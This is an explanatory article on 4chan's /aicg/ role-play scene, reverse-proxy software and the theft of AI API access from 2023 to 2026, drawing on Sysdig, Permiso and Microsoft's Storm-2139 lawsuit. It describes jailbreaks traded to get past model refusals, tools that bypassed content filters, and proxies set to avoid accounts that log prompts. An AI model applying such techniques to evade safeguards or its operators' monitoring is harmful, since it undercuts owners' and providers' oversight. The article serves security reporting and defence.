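# 4chan's /aicg/ reverse proxies and the theft of AI model access

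## 2023: role-play on 4chan and the first shared proxies

From 2023, people who used chatbots for fiction and erotic role-play reached commercial AI models through shared servers run by strangers. Many of these users met in /aicg/, short for "AI Chatbot General", a recurring thread on the anonymous message board 4chan. The servers, known as reverse proxies, forwarded each message to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and charged the use to whatever accounts the operator held keys for. Some operators paid for their keys. Others used leaked or stolen keys, so the bill went to a business or private person who knew nothing about it. By 2024 the theft of model access was known as LLMjacking, and *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), from the cloud-security firm Sysdig, put the possible cost to one victim above $100,000 a day. Microsoft sued a group of proxy operators and users in December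 2024, and by 2026 organised sellers were dealing in stolen access. The evidence connecting this trade to 4chan is much better for some links than for others.

### The thread and the sites around it

/aicg/ is a "general" on /g/, 4chan's technology board. A general is a thread that users start again whenever the old one fills up or drops off the site, so it has no membership list and no owner. The fullest published account is *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a study of harmful chatbots by the network-analysis firm Graphika. It draws on archived 4chan posts and public servers (separate communities) on the chat service Discord. *Character Flaws* reports frequent discussion in /aicg/ and related Discord servers of using access keys to connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some users resold access to keys they had acquired, and the study counts eight services on 4chan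 that helped people reach such models. The research ran to January 2025, so it describes an established scene and is weaker evidence of what the thread was like two years earlier.

It is also unclear when the thread began. Graphika dates weekly character-writing contests in /aicg/ to 2021, but that is probably a mistake, since Character.AI, the site that made this kind of chatbot popular, opened only in September 2022. Much of the other information about the early thread comes from anonymous posts. In comments under a report by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024), for instance, readers accuse particular people of running proxies for /aicg/, but the report itself never mentions 4chan.

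Character.AI soon cracked down on sexual chats. A developer who calls himself Lore told *Fortune* that this policy led him to build a rival, Chub, short for Character Hub (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*). Chub launched in March 2023 as a library where users shared characters. In July it added its own paid chat service, built on Meta's freely available Llama 2 model. The characters come as "cards", small files that hold a personality, a scenario and sample dialogue. Much of the material was sexual, and Graphika found thousands of cards on Chub that presented characters as minors.

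To talk to a character, the user loads its card into a front end. The best known is SillyTavern, free software that volunteers began in February 2023 as an offshoot of an earlier program, TavernAI. It runs on the user's own computer and has no model of its own. Chub Venus was a similar front end that ran in the browser, and by early 2025 it accepted users' keys for Claude and Gemini. (Weiss and Sternlicht list a "Venus AI" separately from Chub, so the name may have covered more than one service.) A reader of /aicg/ could open a character from Chub in SillyTavern, but had to connect a model before chatting with it.

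### Keys, tokens and the bill

Model providers sell that missing part through an API, which lets one program use another. The customer opens an account, registers a credit card and receives an API key, a secret string that their software sends with every request. A key for Microsoft's Azure cloud is a random string of 52 letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) in its suit over proxies. Anyone with a valid key can send requests as the customer from anywhere in the world, and the charges go to the customer's account.

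Providers price the use in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. They count what goes in as well as what comes out, and this makes long role-play surprisingly dear. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the front end has to send the character card and the earlier conversation again with every new line. Take a card of 1,000 tokens and a chat in which each exchange adds 300. Before the *n*th exchange the front end resends 1,000 + 300(*n* − 1) tokens. Over 100 exchanges that comes to

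100 × 1,000 + 300 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 1,585,000 tokens,

about fifty times the length of the finished conversation. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one such chat costs some $16 before the model's replies are counted. The growth slows once the chat exceeds what the model can take in at a time and the front end drops the oldest lines, but a person who plays for hours every day will still run up a considerable bill. A few hundred such people on one key will run up a very large one.

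Filters, as well as cost, made direct access appealing. The bot makers interviewed for 404 Media's 2023 feature *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* complained chiefly about filters. ChatGPT came with standing instructions from OpenAI that users could not edit, and these made it harder to get the model to write erotic scenes. Through the API, users wrote the instructions themselves. The models' training still led them to refuse some requests, and users traded prompts, called jailbreaks, to get around the refusals. A later 404 Media article reported the same frustration with Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, but said that sites like Chub required more technical skill.

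Role-players could run free models at home, and some did. But one maker told 404 Media that these took ten times the effort, and another called the big commercial models "Gods of RP". People who used the commercial models under their own names risked losing access. OpenAI and Anthropic banned users for repeated violations, which cost them both their accounts and their API keys. OpenAI also sent a cease-and-desist letter to the role-play site Janitor AI, whose administrators then had to host a model themselves. When someone used another person's key, the key's owner faced the ban and the bill. The demand for role-play continued into 2024, when it made up about 95 per cent of the prompts that Sysdig captured from intruders.

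### One message through a proxy

When a SillyTavern user types a line to a character, the front end combines the character card, the user's instructions, the earlier conversation and the new line into one request. SillyTavern's documentation is written for people who get a key from each provider, but its *Chat Completions* page also allows for any other server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A proxy is one such server. It receives the request, often with a password or personal code that its operator gave the user.

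The proxy checks the code and the user's remaining allowance, then picks a key from its pool. If a key has hit the provider's request limit, the proxy uses another. If the chosen model belongs to a different company, the proxy also rewrites the request in that company's format. It then forwards the request with the key. The provider checks the key, runs the model, counts the tokens and bills the key's owner. The reply goes back through the proxy to the front end, where it appears like any other chat message.

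Each party along the way has a different view of the traffic:

| Party | Text of the chat | User's network address | API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proxy operator | Yes, and can store it | Yes | Yes |
| Model provider | Passes through its systems | No, only the proxy's | Yes |
| Key's owner | Usually not | No | Yes |

The provider thus sees a valid customer whose traffic comes from an unfamiliar server. It may also have the text of the prompts and replies. Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI service ordinarily keeps them for up to thirty days and lets authorised staff read what its abuse monitoring has flagged. The owner of the key may have only a usage graph and an invoice. Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon's cloud customers use to run Claude and other models, leaves prompts and replies out of its default logs, so an owner who notices a strange bill cannot tell afterwards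 what the model wrote.

Users gave up some privacy in exchange for free access. One bot maker warned in the 404 Media feature that with hosted models there might always be someone "on the other side reading what you write". A proxy added a second party who could read the chats, usually an anonymous operator with no privacy policy.

### A program for sharing one's own key

Many of these servers ran software with a modest stated purpose. The notes to an early version, *OAI Reverse Proxy Server*, describe it as a way for people with an OpenAI key to let a friend use that key. According to the notes, sharing the key itself was dangerous because OpenAI keys gave full control of the account, so a holder could create new keys, cancel existing ones or change the spending limit. Through the proxy, the friend could only generate text. This reasoning is sound, and the design protects an honest owner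 well. It also protects a thief's supply of stolen keys, since users who never see a key cannot take it.

The program later gained features for serving many users. *OAI Reverse Proxy*, a description by the program's developer, khanon, lists support for several providers, rotation among many keys, user accounts with a token quota for each model, and optional logging of complete prompts and replies. Operators could also block network addresses or require an anonymous visitor's computer to solve a puzzle before letting it in.

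Rotation and quotas do not show where the keys came from, because a group pooling keys its members had paid for would want them too. The early notes distinguish trial keys from paid ones, which suggests that some people were using the free credit that came with new accounts. Sysdig, which found OAI Reverse Proxy to be apparently the most popular program of its type, lists paid keys, free trials and theft as sources of the credentials behind role-play front ends, but gives no proportions. A proxy therefore did not necessarily involve theft, although Microsoft alleges that the defendants in its case ran versions of this program on stolen keys. Graphika notes that exchanging API keys breaks the providers' terms of service, whoever paid for them.

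### How keys got loose

Some programmers write a key straight into their source code and later publish the code, forgetting that the key is there. Others put the key in an app or a web page, where anyone who inspects the program can find it. Keys in private storage are safer, but an intruder who breaks into the storage can still take them. Microsoft describes leaks through both public code and breaches in its complaint, and says thieves have built tools that automatically search code collections for keys.

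The security firm Permiso later measured how fast such collection works. In 2024 its researchers deliberately posted a test account's key on GitHub, the largest public site for program code, and within minutes someone was using it in a sexual role-play service, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Permiso suspected a connection with Chub because almost every character name in the captured prompts also appeared there. Chub denied involvement and said it ran its own models on its own machines. The matching names are weak evidence of a connection, since anyone can download a character card from Chub and use it in another front end.

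The best contemporary report on stolen keys from 2023 is about Discord, not 4chan. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* used chat logs, screenshots and interviews to describe a user who advertised stolen OpenAI keys on the Discord server of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. The user had collected them from Replit, a collaborative coding site where projects are public by default, and boasted in March of finding more than 1,000 working keys there after going through about half the results. One stolen key gave access to an account with a usage limit of $150,000. The user shared access to this account for free through a website and a second Discord server, which had 531 members when Vice published. The number of people attached to the OpenAI account rose from 27 to 40 in one day.

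The figure of a thousand keys is the user's own claim. The $150,000 was a limit, and a screenshot showed $1,039.37 spent that month, less than one per cent of it. The second server's membership is not a count of the people who used the stolen account. Still, the report establishes that in 2023 people were openly giving away stolen model access on a mainstream forum's server, with no documented help from /aicg/.

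Replit told Vice that users were responsible for keeping keys out of public code, but said it would review its scanning so that users got a warning. A manager of the r/ChatGPT server said the moderators were banning the user. OpenAI said it automatically scanned large public code collections and revoked any keys it found, and it advised customers who suspected a leak to replace the key at once. The user had called the whole thing "just borrowing" and predicted that OpenAI would end up paying. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Vice asked whether it would.

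## 2024: stolen cloud accounts and measured costs

The Discord user in Vice's report only had to search public code for keys. By the spring of 2024, intruders were also breaking into servers and stealing credentials for whole cloud accounts, which can be used to run Claude and models from several other companies.

### An unpatched server and ten AI services

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for Sysdig, describes one such break-in. The intruders got in through a security flaw, catalogued in 2021, in a web server's old version of Laravel, a common toolkit for building websites. They took cloud credentials from the server, entered the owner's cloud account and tried to run Anthropic's Claude models there. Sysdig also found the script behind these requests, which could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and ElevenLabs, which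 sells synthetic voices. The intruders tested what each credential could do without running real prompts, and they checked whether their chats would be recorded.

The script's code referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, the software behind many role-play proxies, and somebody tried to use the victim's models with a program whose identifying label matched it. Brucato wrote at the outset that the attackers intended to sell access to other criminals, but the evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. Brucato inferred a financial motive from the signs of a proxy, allowed that the intruders might have wanted the models' output as training data, and named no buyer or price. People in the role-play scene also gave stolen access away, so the software is good evidence that access was shared, but not that it was sold. KrebsOnSecurity later wrote that Sysdig's researchers had found the attackers selling access,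 which overstates what the researchers saw.

### How the bill could reach $46,080 a day

Brucato reported no actual bill. The study's best-known figure, over $46,000 a day, is a ceiling worked out from Amazon's prices and limits for Claude 2. Amazon charged $0.008 for 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 for 1,000 tokens of output, an average of $0.016. The initial limit was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, a region being one of the areas into which Amazon divides its data centres. Brucato imagined an intruder who used the whole allowance in four regions, day and night:

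500,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.016 = $8 a minute in one region

$8 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Real use would nearly always cost less. To reach the ceiling, an intruder has to use 2.88 billion tokens a day without a pause, while neither the owner nor Amazon steps in. The average price also assumes as much output as input. In a long role-play nearly all the tokens are input, so the average falls towards $0.008 per thousand tokens, which would lower the ceiling to about $23,000 a day. A customer with a higher limit from Amazon could lose more. The owner may also lose the service for a time, because an intruder who uses up the allowance leaves none for the company's own programs.

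In September 2024 Sysdig raised the figure to over $100,000 a day because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost more. The firm said the cost was two to three times higher, which would raise the old ceiling to between $92,000 and $138,000. With the original limits, an average price of about $0.035 per 1,000 tokens is enough to exceed $100,000, so the higher figure is the same worst case with a more expensive model. Sysdig has a commercial interest in large numbers, because it sells software that detects these intrusions, and Brucato's study recommends that software. Permiso, the other firm with detailed data from that year, also sells security products.

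### What intruders did with Bedrock

Sysdig's September report has better evidence than the cost ceiling, because by then the firm had recorded several months of intruders' activity on Bedrock, including many of their prompts. It counted more than 85,000 requests, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. The usual traffic was hundreds of requests a day. The 11 July burst averaged between five and six requests a second, far more than one person could type. Either a shared server with many users or an automated script could have produced it.

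Sysdig caught one intruder asking a model to write a script that sent Claude 3 Opus one request after another through a proxy, discarded refusals and saved the remaining conversations to files. Sysdig presented this as a case of attackers using AI to build their tools. The script also looks like a way to collect training data, the other motive Brucato had suggested in May.

About 95 per cent of the prompts were role-play, most of it adult material. Sysdig put English at 80 per cent and Korean at 10 per cent, with Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese making up the rest. It is unclear which prompts these figures cover. Sysdig gave them after writing that it had filtered the results to about 4,800 prompts because so much of the content was role-play. That is between 5 and 6 per cent of the 85,000 prompts, roughly what would remain if the firm had removed the role-play. If it did,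 the language figures, including the Korean share, cover only the prompts that were not role-play.

Some of the other uses were ordinary. One person sent a picture of a puzzle and asked for help getting a perfect score. Another was working on a degree project, a chatbot that would give students their timetables and marks. Sysdig used names in the text to place this user at a university in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig treated the case as sanctions evasion and believed the student had reached Claude through a bot hosted abroad. It called the student an attacker, but someone who uses another person's bot for coursework may not know whose account is being charged.

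It is hard to know how far the 95 per cent figure applies beyond these accounts. Sysdig could read prompts only from intruders who had not checked whether the account recorded them. OAI Reverse Proxy, the most popular proxy program, by default refuses accounts that record prompts, so it should hardly appear in the sample unless operators had changed the setting. The two July bursts make up nearly nine-tenths of all requests, so one or two busy servers could have almost entirely determined the result. Counting prompts also gives more weight to role-players, who send one with every line of a conversation, than to people who ask for help once. All the requests went to Bedrock, so the figures leave out stolen OpenAI and Azure keys. They do establish that people ran large volumes of role-play on stolen Bedrock access in the summer of 2024.

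### Permiso's bait key

Thieves who found an AWS key had traditionally used it to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. On 20 February 2024 Permiso first saw one use a client's key for Bedrock instead. Several similar cases followed, nearly always after a client had left a key exposed on GitHub. None of these clients had switched on prompt logging, so nobody could tell what the intruders had generated. To find out, Permiso deliberately leaked a test key for an AWS account that it had set up as a honeypot with full logging. *When AI Gets Hijacked* (2024) describes the test.

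| Date in 2024 | Intruders | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Try the key on Bedrock within minutes | Finds the exposed key and emails Permiso |
| 1 August | Continue their attempts | Finds the key again and applies a quarantine that leaves Bedrock open |
| 5 August | One actor's requests rise into the thousands | |
| 6 August | | Blocks the account's further use of Bedrock |

In Permiso's own timeline, strangers tried the key almost at once, but the surge in use that filled the logs came nearly six weeks later. KrebsOnSecurity, by contrast, reported on 3 October that a sex-chat service picked up the key within minutes.

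Over two days the intruders made more than 75,000 successful model requests, almost all for sexual role-play. Permiso found that a small percentage of the role-play depicted child sexual abuse. AWS billed the firm $3,500 for the two days, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that most of this came from the 75,000 requests. The cost was about $1,750 a day, roughly 4 per cent of Brucato's ceiling, and less than five cents a request.

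This is an actual bill, although AWS's block cut it short. At the same price per request, the three-hour burst that Sysdig recorded would have cost about $2,800, and a full day at that pace about $23,000. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of requests may have differed in length and model, but it suggests that a busy proxy could run up a five-figure bill in a day if nobody stopped it. Neither firm measured a cost close to six figures.

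Almost all the prompts came from one network address in Moldova, which hosted no public website. Permiso concluded that the attacker was running a role-play service. Ian Ahl, the firm's head of threat research, told KrebsOnSecurity that operators of such services charged subscribers and hijacked other people's accounts to avoid paying for the models. The prompts are not evidence of payment, because a free proxy shared by role-players would look much the same to AWS, as one address sending thousands of unrelated chats.

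The researchers suspected Chub because the character names matched. They called this evidence compelling but circumstantial and said they were "still not sure" which service was responsible. Chub denied involvement to KrebsOnSecurity, saying that people taking part in such attacks could use any of the many interfaces that accept a user's key. It said it did not "participate in, enable or condone any illegal activity whatsoever".

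Shortly before Permiso published its report, Chub removed a category containing about 3,000 of its most extreme characters. Permiso had by then privately warned some of the parties, and KrebsOnSecurity had begun making inquiries, so the removal may well have been a response. It is not evidence of who ran the server in Moldova.

Permiso also searched for the jailbreaks it had found in the prompts, which led it to several communities where people exchanged jailbreaks, character bots and proxies for models on AWS, Azure and Google's cloud. Keys stolen from its clients had also often ended up in reverse proxies, most commonly OAI Reverse Proxy, though another open-source program, One API, was becoming more common. Neither Permiso nor Sysdig names 4chan in its report. Their findings connect the thefts to the kind of software and role-play that people discussed in /aicg/, but people also used the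 same software and characters well outside the thread.

### AWS closes a gap

AWS had noticed the exposed key on the first day, but its quarantine had a gap. The quarantine is a ready-made list of prohibitions that AWS attaches to a key it believes has leaked. The list blocked actions such as starting new virtual servers, but in August it did not cover Bedrock, so the surge could still begin four days after AWS had quarantined the key. AWS's automated systems cut off Bedrock about 35 hours into the surge, 42 days after the first misuse.

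AWS told KrebsOnSecurity that its services were working securely and as designed. It said the researchers had ignored basic security practice by publishing a key and had then chosen not to act on the warnings. The researchers had done both deliberately, to run a honeypot. But a customer who missed a warning email while on holiday would have been just as exposed, and a quarantine is most useful to such customers.

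According to its page for the quarantine policy, AWS edited the policy on 2 October 2024, one day before Permiso and KrebsOnSecurity published their reports. The edited policy denies five Bedrock actions, which cover running a model and obtaining access to a new one. AWS confirmed to KrebsOnSecurity that Bedrock was a new addition. AWS had received Permiso's complete logs in August, so the research probably contributed to the change, though AWS was also considering other attacks. In *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, written for Sysdig, Clark (2024) counted about 29 new prohibitions and traced some of them to cryptocurrency mining and spam. A newer version of the policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, still denies the five Bedrock actions.

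Clark pointed out that the change helps only when AWS already suspects a key. AWS finds many leaked keys by scanning public code on GitHub, and it would find a key like Permiso's that way. The credentials in Brucato's case came from inside a compromised server, so unless somebody later posted them in public code, AWS would have to notice the intruder's behaviour instead.

Anthropic met Permiso in August, on the day Permiso first contacted it, and received the logs. In September it confirmed that it knew of the jailbreaks and was working to counter them. It also told KrebsOnSecurity that it used advice from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to update the classifiers that detect forbidden content and to adjust its models. Its public statement to Permiso called jailbreaks "an industry-wide concern". These replies addressed the models' output, while AWS was responsible for keys and billing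 on Bedrock.

### An old key at LessWrong

LessWrong, a discussion forum with a small staff, also had a break-in at about this time. Its team told users that someone had used an old AWS key to generate millions of tokens from Claude models on Bedrock. The direct loss may have been small, since a million tokens cost $16 at Brucato's average price for Claude 2. The team was more worried that it did not know how the key had leaked, because most of the ways an intruder could have found it would also have exposed the credentials for the forum's database, which held users' private messages.

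The database contained keys for other AI services, which anyone searching it by hand would have found easily, but nobody appeared to have used them. The team took some comfort from this, since it suggested a largely automated campaign that spent little time on any one victim. They replaced the relevant credentials and told users not to expect the security of a company like Google. In April 2026, an administrator wrote in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* that thieves would probably scan a stolen copy of the database for AI keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

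In the discussion after the break-in, the team and one of the forum's readers gave several reasons to think more than one group was at work. The software label in LessWrong's logs was not on Permiso's list, and the network addresses the team sampled did not match either, although intruders who route their traffic through hijacked machines can easily change addresses. Permiso had recorded attempts from twelve networks and tracked the Moldovan operation separately from other clusters of activity. The reader added that a sex-chat service could buy access from many thieves without asking where it came from.

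The reader also reasoned that if beginners were working alongside well-established operators, quite a lot of groups were probably competing. Some calls in LessWrong's logs had failed because of mistakes in the request and then succeeded on a later try, which suggested to the team that the system was still being built. But a Reddit user who said he regularly used such proxies reported that people had discussed them openly on 4chan for at least a year.

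This last argument is weaker than the others because the failed calls may have been automated tests of the key, like those in Brucato's study. The software label from LessWrong shows the same version of Amazon's programming library on Windows as a log that Brucato published, with only a slightly newer version of Python. But many honest programmers used that library, and thieves copy each other's scripts, so the match does not prove a common culprit. One network address appears in both Sysdig's September logs and Permiso's list, so the two firms may have watched some of the same people. The most likely explanation seems to be that several groups used some of the same tools.

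## December 2024 to 2025: Microsoft's lawsuit and paid proxies

In July 2024, while strangers were using Permiso's bait key on Bedrock, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone had stolen a customer's key for an image generator and was making sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon turned up on an anonymous message board, according to a feature Microsoft published in May 2025. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E.

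In its amended complaint, Microsoft dates the misuse from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. It alleges that the defendants would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys. Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers, according to what appear to be its own slides on the website of NCSL, an association of US state legislatures. The complaint gives no figure for what the thefts cost those customers, only the amounts that the law requires, such as a loss to Microsoft of at least $5,000 in a year.

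Microsoft's public statements describe keys that customers had left exposed on public sites. In its complaint, however, Microsoft said that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data.

### From a sealed suit to named defendants

On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists it as a trademark suit before Judge Michael Nachmanoff. Microsoft filed under seal, and the court let it seize a website before the papers became public on 10 January 2025. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, published that day, Microsoft lawyer Masada alleged that the group resold access to the stolen accounts. Masada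 hoped the seized site would help Microsoft "decipher how these services are monetized", so the company apparently still knew little about the money involved.

The amended complaint followed on 27 February and named four people, known online as Fiz (Iran), Drago (United Kingdom), cg-dot (Hong Kong) and Asakuri (Vietnam). A temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction had allowed the seizure, but a judge can grant either without deciding whether the accusations are true. The following account is therefore Microsoft's side of the case.

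To justify suing foreign residents in a Virginia court, Microsoft pointed out that companies in the state manage all web addresses ending in .org and .net, which would connect much of the internet to Virginia. A more specific link is a rented Amazon server in the state, where the defendants' system allegedly stored its pictures.

### The alleged scheme

Microsoft describes two programs, de3u and a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, and a supply of stolen keys. De3u ran on the user's computer and provided a simple interface for generating images with DALL-E. Fiz allegedly controlled its code and download page. De3u sent each request to a server running the proxy, which passed it to Azure using a stolen key. The server then saved the image and returned it to the user.

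People allegedly made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft left the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings to protect the victims, so outsiders have only its description of the images. The slides list children among the targets of abusive images and mention reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the complaint does not allege that any image showed a child.

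Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a post published with the amended complaint, calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the pictures. The division isn't strict, since Microsoft's chart lists Fiz as a provider although Fiz allegedly created de3u.

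The complaint lists seven unnamed users and accuses four of them of making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly got into Microsoft's systems but do not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft's May 2025 feature says the complaint accuses ten people of using the tools to make prohibited images, but the February text accuses only four.

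Microsoft makes seven legal claims:

| Claim | Meaning in brief | People it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Entering Microsoft's computers without permission and causing a loss | Fiz, Drago, Asakuri, an unnamed person in Austria and all seven users |
| Copyright: circumvention | Getting past a digital lock on copyrighted software, here the key system that guards Azure | The same people |
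| Copyright: trafficking | Supplying tools made mainly to get past such a lock | Fiz, Drago, Asakuri, cg-dot and the person in Austria |
| Trademark | Making or spreading images whose hidden data misleadingly named Microsoft as the source | Fiz, Drago, Asakuri, the person in Austria and four users |
| Racketeering | Running a continuing group through repeated fraud | Fiz, Drago, Asakuri, cg-dot, the person in Austria and four users |
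| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | Interfering with someone else's property, here Microsoft's computers | The same people as for computer fraud |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | Knowingly disrupting Microsoft's contracts by draining its customers' accounts | The same people as for computer fraud |

The three users with no prohibited pictures still face four of the seven claims, because those claims depend on how a person gained access. They would also apply to someone who used a stolen key to draw a landscape. The claims cover the person in Austria, but the list of defendants at the head of the complaint omits them.

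The copyright claims concern Microsoft's own software, not the ownership of the pictures. As an alternative to proving its actual losses, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million on each of the two claims. The racketeering claim would triple any damages under it, although collecting them from people in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult.

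The trademark claim relies on a label that Azure attaches to the images it generates. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants' system could remove this label, and an image without it could not mislead anyone in the way the claim describes. But many of the images must have kept it, because Microsoft says the label helped its investigators trace them.

### Is the proxy software itself unlawful?

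According to the complaint, the defendants created the proxy software and designed it specifically to carry requests from de3u to Microsoft. This does not fit what other sources report about OAI Reverse Proxy. Brucato found signs of the program around stolen Bedrock access in May 2024, two months before Microsoft noticed the misuse. The developer's description covers several companies' models, and the complaint itself mentions versions for Google's cloud and other services. The claim is more plausible if Microsoft means only the defendants' modified copies.

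The trafficking claim depends on a tool's main purpose, and this tool's stated purpose was to let someone share their own key with a friend. Doing so may breach Microsoft's customer agreement, which forbids customers from renting out or lending its products, but it is much less serious than breaking into an account.

By default, the program refuses AWS accounts that record prompts, which supports Microsoft's view. An honest group could want this for privacy, but it is especially useful to people using a stranger's account who do not want the owner to read their chats. Still, the program works with paid keys as well as stolen ones, so it is not obviously a tool for theft. Microsoft has a stronger argument about de3u, which it says had features that helped users bypass its content filters.

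The court may never have to rule on the original program. Microsoft first sued a person in Illinois whom it links to that code, then dropped those claims "without prejudice", which leaves it free to sue again. It said it wanted to avoid complications if civil and criminal proceedings ran at the same time. Dropping the claims for that reason is not an admission that the software is lawful, and it does not mean that prosecutors have charged anyone.

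The case against cg-dot, who allegedly adapted the proxy for Google's cloud, is now the closest thing to a test of whether writing the software is enough to make someone liable. Microsoft accuses cg-dot of trafficking and racketeering but does not include them in its claims about breaking into Azure. The test is imperfect because Microsoft says cg-dot also had access to what appear to be stolen Google keys.

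### Accusations after the seizure

Proxy users reacted strongly to the seizure and the unsealed papers. Anonymous posters guessed at the defendants' identities, and one posted what was supposedly Fiz's real name. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

The lawyers also received emails, including several from suspected members of the group who blamed somebody else. One sender described a Discord server that sold Azure keys and a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Nobody has publicly verified that number, and it could include people who signed up once and never came back. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*, the same sender wrote that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything". Another email, dated 11 January, told the lawyers to look for Drago.

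People who send such messages have an obvious reason to blame others, but the remark about the "old guys" concerns a weakness in the case. The three alleged suppliers in the original suit were Fiz, the person in Illinois and the person in Austria. Microsoft said in January that the group resold access, and the amended complaint alleges that Fiz, Asakuri, Drago, the person in Austria "and/or" cg-dot sold it. With that wording, Microsoft does not have to say which of them took money. The first email named Drago and Asakuri, who both became defendants in February. Microsoft says anonymous tips helped it identify defendants, though it also had evidence from the seized site.

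The first email also accused the operators of stealing keys while pretending that people had donated them. If so, some users may have believed the keys were donated. The complaint, however, alleges that all seven users acted knowingly.

Microsoft has not named the message board where it found the stolen keys. Its feature calls the board "an anonymous message board known for spreading hateful material", which fits 4chan but also other sites. The complaint and the February post do not mention 4chan, and CyberScoop refers only to "chat forums". In one of Microsoft's screenshots, an anonymous poster suggests that there is enough information about the lawyers to make "cards" of them. This is probably a joke about the character cards used in AI role-play, and it is stronger evidence of a link to that scene than the board's anonymity is. Suspecting /aicg/ is reasonable, but none of these sources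 proves the connection.

Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025), published on 7 February, reports that people who use AI models for role-play and sexual material prefer to communicate on 4chan and Discord, and that they share access through public and private proxies. Sysdig does not connect these people to Storm-2139. It found five scripts for testing or using stolen credentials, four of which had "drago" in their names, but it did not attribute them to the defendant, and anyone can choose that name.

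### Thirty dollars a month

Sysdig found more than twenty proxies, over a dozen of which used stolen credentials. Operators added new models quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and one proxy's developer added it within days. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the same developer added it the next day. One server already held 55 DeepSeek keys.

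Another proxy sold access through an online shop for $30 for thirty days. It displayed its own usage figures, which started again from zero whenever the server restarted. Sysdig captured them after about four and a half days of operation:

| Item | Logged since the last restart |
|---|---|
| Requests | 132,651 |
| Tokens | 2.213 billion |
| Cost by the proxy's own count | $21,868 |
| Cost of Claude 3 Opus alone | $12,984 |
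| People using it at that moment | 18 |

The proxy priced every token at the input rate, which was lower than the output rate. Sysdig recalculated the bill using the average of the two rates and got almost $50,000. But requests averaged nearly 16,700 tokens, far longer than a normal chat reply, so most of those tokens must have been earlier conversation resent as input. If replies averaged 500 tokens, the bill would be about $24,000. The proxy's figure is therefore probably much closer to the true cost than Sysdig's.

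Even the lower figure is about $4,800 a day, compared with $1,750 for Permiso's bait key. Subscribers paid $1 a day, so the operator would have needed about 4,800 of them to cover the cost of the models, and somebody else was very likely paying. Claude models on AWS accounted for more than four-fifths of the logged cost, and the proxy held a single AWS key when Sysdig looked. If it had used that key throughout, one AWS customer was facing a bill of nearly $18,000, but the operator may have gone through several keys in that time.

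Sysdig also writes of victims losing hundreds of thousands of dollars, but its evidence for this is poor. It made its table of possible monthly costs by asking ChatGPT, whose answers range from about $7,000 for DeepSeek's R1 to nearly $13 million for IBM's Watson. These figures assume nonstop use, so they don't show what any victim paid.

Microsoft wrote in February that the reaction to its suit showed a "powerful deterrent impact" on the group's members. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, had called the suit a positive step that might not matter in the end. Sysdig's findings on the wider market support Schneier's doubts. A developer added R1 eleven days after the court papers became public, and operators were still selling access openly. But Sysdig did not count proxies before and after the seizure, so the suit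 could have frightened off some operators.

The evidence that the lawsuit deterred the group itself is mixed. Its members turned on each other and gave Microsoft information, which must have made it harder for them to work together. Yet in its amended complaint, Microsoft calls the defendants a continuing threat and says they would probably resume if they got more keys. Microsoft needed to argue this to obtain a permanent injunction, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. Microsoft also says it had already stopped the use of those stolen keys in September, three months before it sued, by replacing them.

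Microsoft was preparing to refer suspects to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. For Storm-2139, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions only the seizure. It reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other groups, so it would probably have mentioned a conviction in the Storm-2139 case too. Microsoft could more easily have left out a default judgment or a quiet dismissal.

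## 2026: organised resale and the defences against it

The trade in cheap access to AI models continued after Microsoft seized one website. By the end of 2025, some sellers were also looking for AI servers that companies had put on the internet without a password, because these required no stolen key.

### Servers left open

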